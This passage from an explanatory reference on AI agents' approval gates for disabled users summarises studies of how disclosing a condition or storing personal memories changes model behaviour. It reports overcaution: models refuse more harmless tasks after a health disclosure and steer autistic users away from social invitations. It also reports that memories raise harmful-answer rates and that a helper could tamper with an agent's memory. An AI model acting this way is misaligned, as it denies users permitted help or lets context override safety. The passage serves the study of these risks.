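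Adding the professionals' top five facts shrank the gap between o3's two ratings for highly vulnerable clients from about 1.8 points to 0.8 in finance, and from more than two points to about 1.4 in health. The gap in finance fell by more than half, though Kempermann and colleagues call the impact minimal.

The choice of what to disclose could matter more to someone who mentions only one thing. On dieting, professionals ranked health first, while users ranked age first. A 17-year-old girl with anorexia who followed the users' ranking would mention her age but not her anorexia.

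The models never received all 14 facts, although o3 did. The remaining gap could therefore come from facts the models lacked or from facts they had but failed to use. An agent with the full profile might do better, but the user would have to reveal much more.

### When disclosure makes a model too cautious

Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested eight models as tool-using agents on 176 tasks, in both harmless and harmful versions. Some requests began with a few ordinary sentences about the user's job and hobbies, and others also included "I have a mental health condition."

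Claude Opus 4.5 refused 28% of the harmless tasks with no introduction, 38% with the ordinary introduction, and 46% when the introduction included the health sentence. Ordinary details accounted for over half of the rise. Across the eight models, adding the health sentence had a modest further effect that was usually not statistically significant. In a smaller test with three models, the sentence "I have a physical disability" had no consistent effect.

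A refusal can be worse than a needless stop because it leaves the user with no prompt to approve. Newer models have replaced the ones Yildirim tested and may behave differently, but users can't easily predict what adding a sentence about their health will change.

Disclosure can also change what a model recommends. For *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 345,000 responses from six older models to questions about everyday social choices. When the user mentioned being autistic, the models were on average 2.4 times as likely to recommend declining a social invitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining 74% of the time with the disclosure and 16% without it. The models also leaned towards advising against dates, confrontations and new experiences.

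An agent that handles invitations could act on this tendency by declining them without asking the user. Declining an invitation spends no money and looks harmless, so a gate might let it through. In this reference's model, the disclosure would have raised p, the chance that the action is wrong for this user.

### When personal history makes a model less cautious

However, harmless stored memories of a user's everyday life can lead a model to assume that the user has a good reason for making a harmful request. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents PS-Bench, a benchmark that compares how models respond to harmful requests with and without such memories.

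Guo and colleagues tested five models with each of five memory systems. Memory raised the rate of harmful answers in all 25 combinations, by between 15.8% and 243.7% compared with the same model without memory. The smallest increase was with GPT-4o-mini, from 23.1% to 26.8% of requests, and the largest was with DeepSeek-V3.2, from 9.0% to 30.9%. In one part of the study, the rate rose most for an invented user who was grieving and relied on the assistant for emotional support.

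Guo and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini with three of the memory systems and found that a short reminder not to let personal information excuse an unsafe request cut harmful answers by about 27% on average. With one of the systems, the reminder also made the model clearly worse at answering questions about the user's history.

DeepSeek's model had opposite results in the two studies. In Yildirim's test, it refused 48% of harmful tasks when the user gave no introduction and 62% when the introduction mentioned a mental health condition. In PS-Bench, personal memories made it give more harmful answers. The studies used different requests and scoring, so comparing them can't show why the results differ. Perhaps a stated health condition works as a warning, while a long record of ordinary life makes the user seem trustworthy.

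The PS-Bench systems could only converse, so nobody knows how large the effect would be on an agent's actions. Still, it is a reason for concern about an automatic reviewer that reads the user's history. A shopper's severe allergy should make the reviewer stricter about granola, but the same shopper's liking for new brands might make it more lenient, and it would have to decide which fact matters more.

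### What people want to disclose

Wohn and colleagues also interviewed 11 autistic adults in the United States and showed them examples of how disclosure changed the models' advice. Some found the cautious answers infantilizing. One man said, "It's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." A woman appreciated the cautious answers because she didn't want an AI to push her into burnout. If people with the same diagnosis disagree about the same advice, an agent can't determine how cautious to be from the diagnosis alone.

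Most participants said they would still mention their autism when asking for personal advice, and only one said he would not. Several preferred to describe particular traits or needs, and some wanted a menu where they could enter these. One woman said she might disclose it only in a temporary chat, so it wouldn't shape every later answer. The participants volunteered for a study about autism and AI, so they may be more willing to disclose than other autistic people. Wohn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which some autistic people worried about stigma from the model, or about leaks that would reveal their autism.

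Leaks are a greater danger with an agent than with a chatbot, because an agent also sends messages and fills in forms. An agent that knew about the woman's injury could mention it to an employer while explaining why she needed a later meeting. The fact may also be difficult to delete afterwards. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report from a workshop of 30 experts, warns that an agent's stored experiences can be hard to separate from the information it needs to keep working.

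Not disclosing a disability protects a user only partly, because the agent may infer one and act on that guess. According to the same report, an agent could infer poor eyesight from frequent requests to read messages aloud.

### Designing for what a person can do

Ability-based design adapts software to people without asking for a diagnosis. In *Ability-Based Design* (2011), Wobbrock, Kane and colleagues introduced the approach and argued that designers should ask what a person can do, rather than what disability they have. The system should then adapt to those abilities so that the person doesn't have to work around it.

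Wobbrock and colleagues' main example is SUPPLE, software that gives users a few pointing, clicking and dragging tasks, measures how they perform, and rearranges and resizes the controls to suit each user. It can do this without information on whether a user's slow clicks come from Parkinson's disease or a broken wrist. They distinguish this measurement from a clinical assessment, which usually describes a person too broadly for software to work out how large a button should be.

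*Ability-Based Design*, a later article of the same name (Wobbrock, Gajos and colleagues, 2018), explains why designing for an average user fails. The US Air Force once designed cockpits around the average measurements of 4,063 pilots. One of its scientists compared each pilot with the average on ten important dimensions and found that none was close to the average on all ten, even with a generous margin.

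An agent could apply the same method to its approval prompts. It could measure how long a user takes to reach "Approve" and extend the time limit, or show a few practice prompts containing mistakes to see which layout helps the user catch the most. These measurements would improve its estimates of c, the burden of answering, and q, the chance that the user catches an error.

Pointing tests wouldn't reveal L, the loss from a mistake. They can't show, for example, that a calendar entry is a care visit or that a shopper has an allergy. Ability is also hard to measure. According to *Characterizing “Motor Ability” for Ability-Based Design* (2024), ability-based design had never properly defined it.

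### Three ways for a gate to learn about the user

A gate can get information about a user from a condition they declare, preferences they state, or their behavior. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Source | Possible missed stop | Possible needless stop | How someone else with access could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared condition: "I have a spinal cord injury" | The agent moves a care visit because nothing connects the entry to the injury | It asks about every thermostat change, although this user's temperature control is normal | A relative enters a diagnosis to justify approving everything himself |
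| Stated preference: "Always ask before changing transport" | It moves a dialysis appointment and leaves the van booked for the old time | It asks about a bus ticket that the user could easily replace | A partner deletes the rule |
| Inference from behavior | It takes a run of tired approvals as a sign that the user doesn't want prompts | It takes a switch user's slow answers as confusion and asks more often | A carer approves his own purchases until they look normal |

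Declaring a condition helps most when the condition points directly to a hazard. A gate can work out which products to stop from "I'm allergic to peanuts," but not which invitations to accept from "I'm autistic." A declaration can also cover situations the user hasn't thought of. An agent that has been told about a user's spinal cord injury might treat an overheated room as dangerous before the user has written a rule about heating.

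Users can state when they want the agent to ask for approval without revealing why. Many people might want an agent to ask before it changes their transport, so that rule reveals little about a user's health. The earlier test with simulated sitcom characters also showed that agents can follow a stated preference much more easily than they can infer one. But the user has to foresee the problem and remember to update the rule.

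Inferring an impairment is the riskiest of the three. Suppose 2% of an agent's users have a memory impairment, and a detector correctly flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, it would flag 180 people who have the impairment and 490 who don't. Nearly three-quarters of the people flagged would therefore get protections designed for an impairment they don't have. Even a correct guess can lead to over-protection, as people with mild cognitive impairment described in their interviews.

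The risk depends on what the agent does with its inference about the user. Giving a slow user more time to answer does little harm if the agent has misread the situation, but sending their payments to a relative for approval could take away a decision they were able to make. An agent could therefore adjust time limits and layout by itself, but get the user's consent before changing their authority.

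### When someone else controls the account

Some disabled people rely on a partner, relative or care worker to set up their devices, and that person may know the password. An agent might then treat the helper's choices as the user's. The workshop report warns that anyone who can alter an agent's memory could mislead its user and distort what the agent does later. None of the studies above tested how a dishonest helper might exploit this.

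The agent could wait a day before it removes a stop, and notify the user through a channel that the helper doesn't control. This would give the user time to object if a partner deleted the rule about transport. But a user who finds a prompt painful to answer would have to put up with it for another day, and the notice would offer no protection if the partner reads all the user's messages.

Extra stops can also be used to control the user. A helper who makes himself the approver for every taxi can keep the user at home while the settings look protective. A change that gives another person power over the user's decisions therefore needs the same delay and notice as one that removes a stop, and the user should be able to reverse it without that person's approval.
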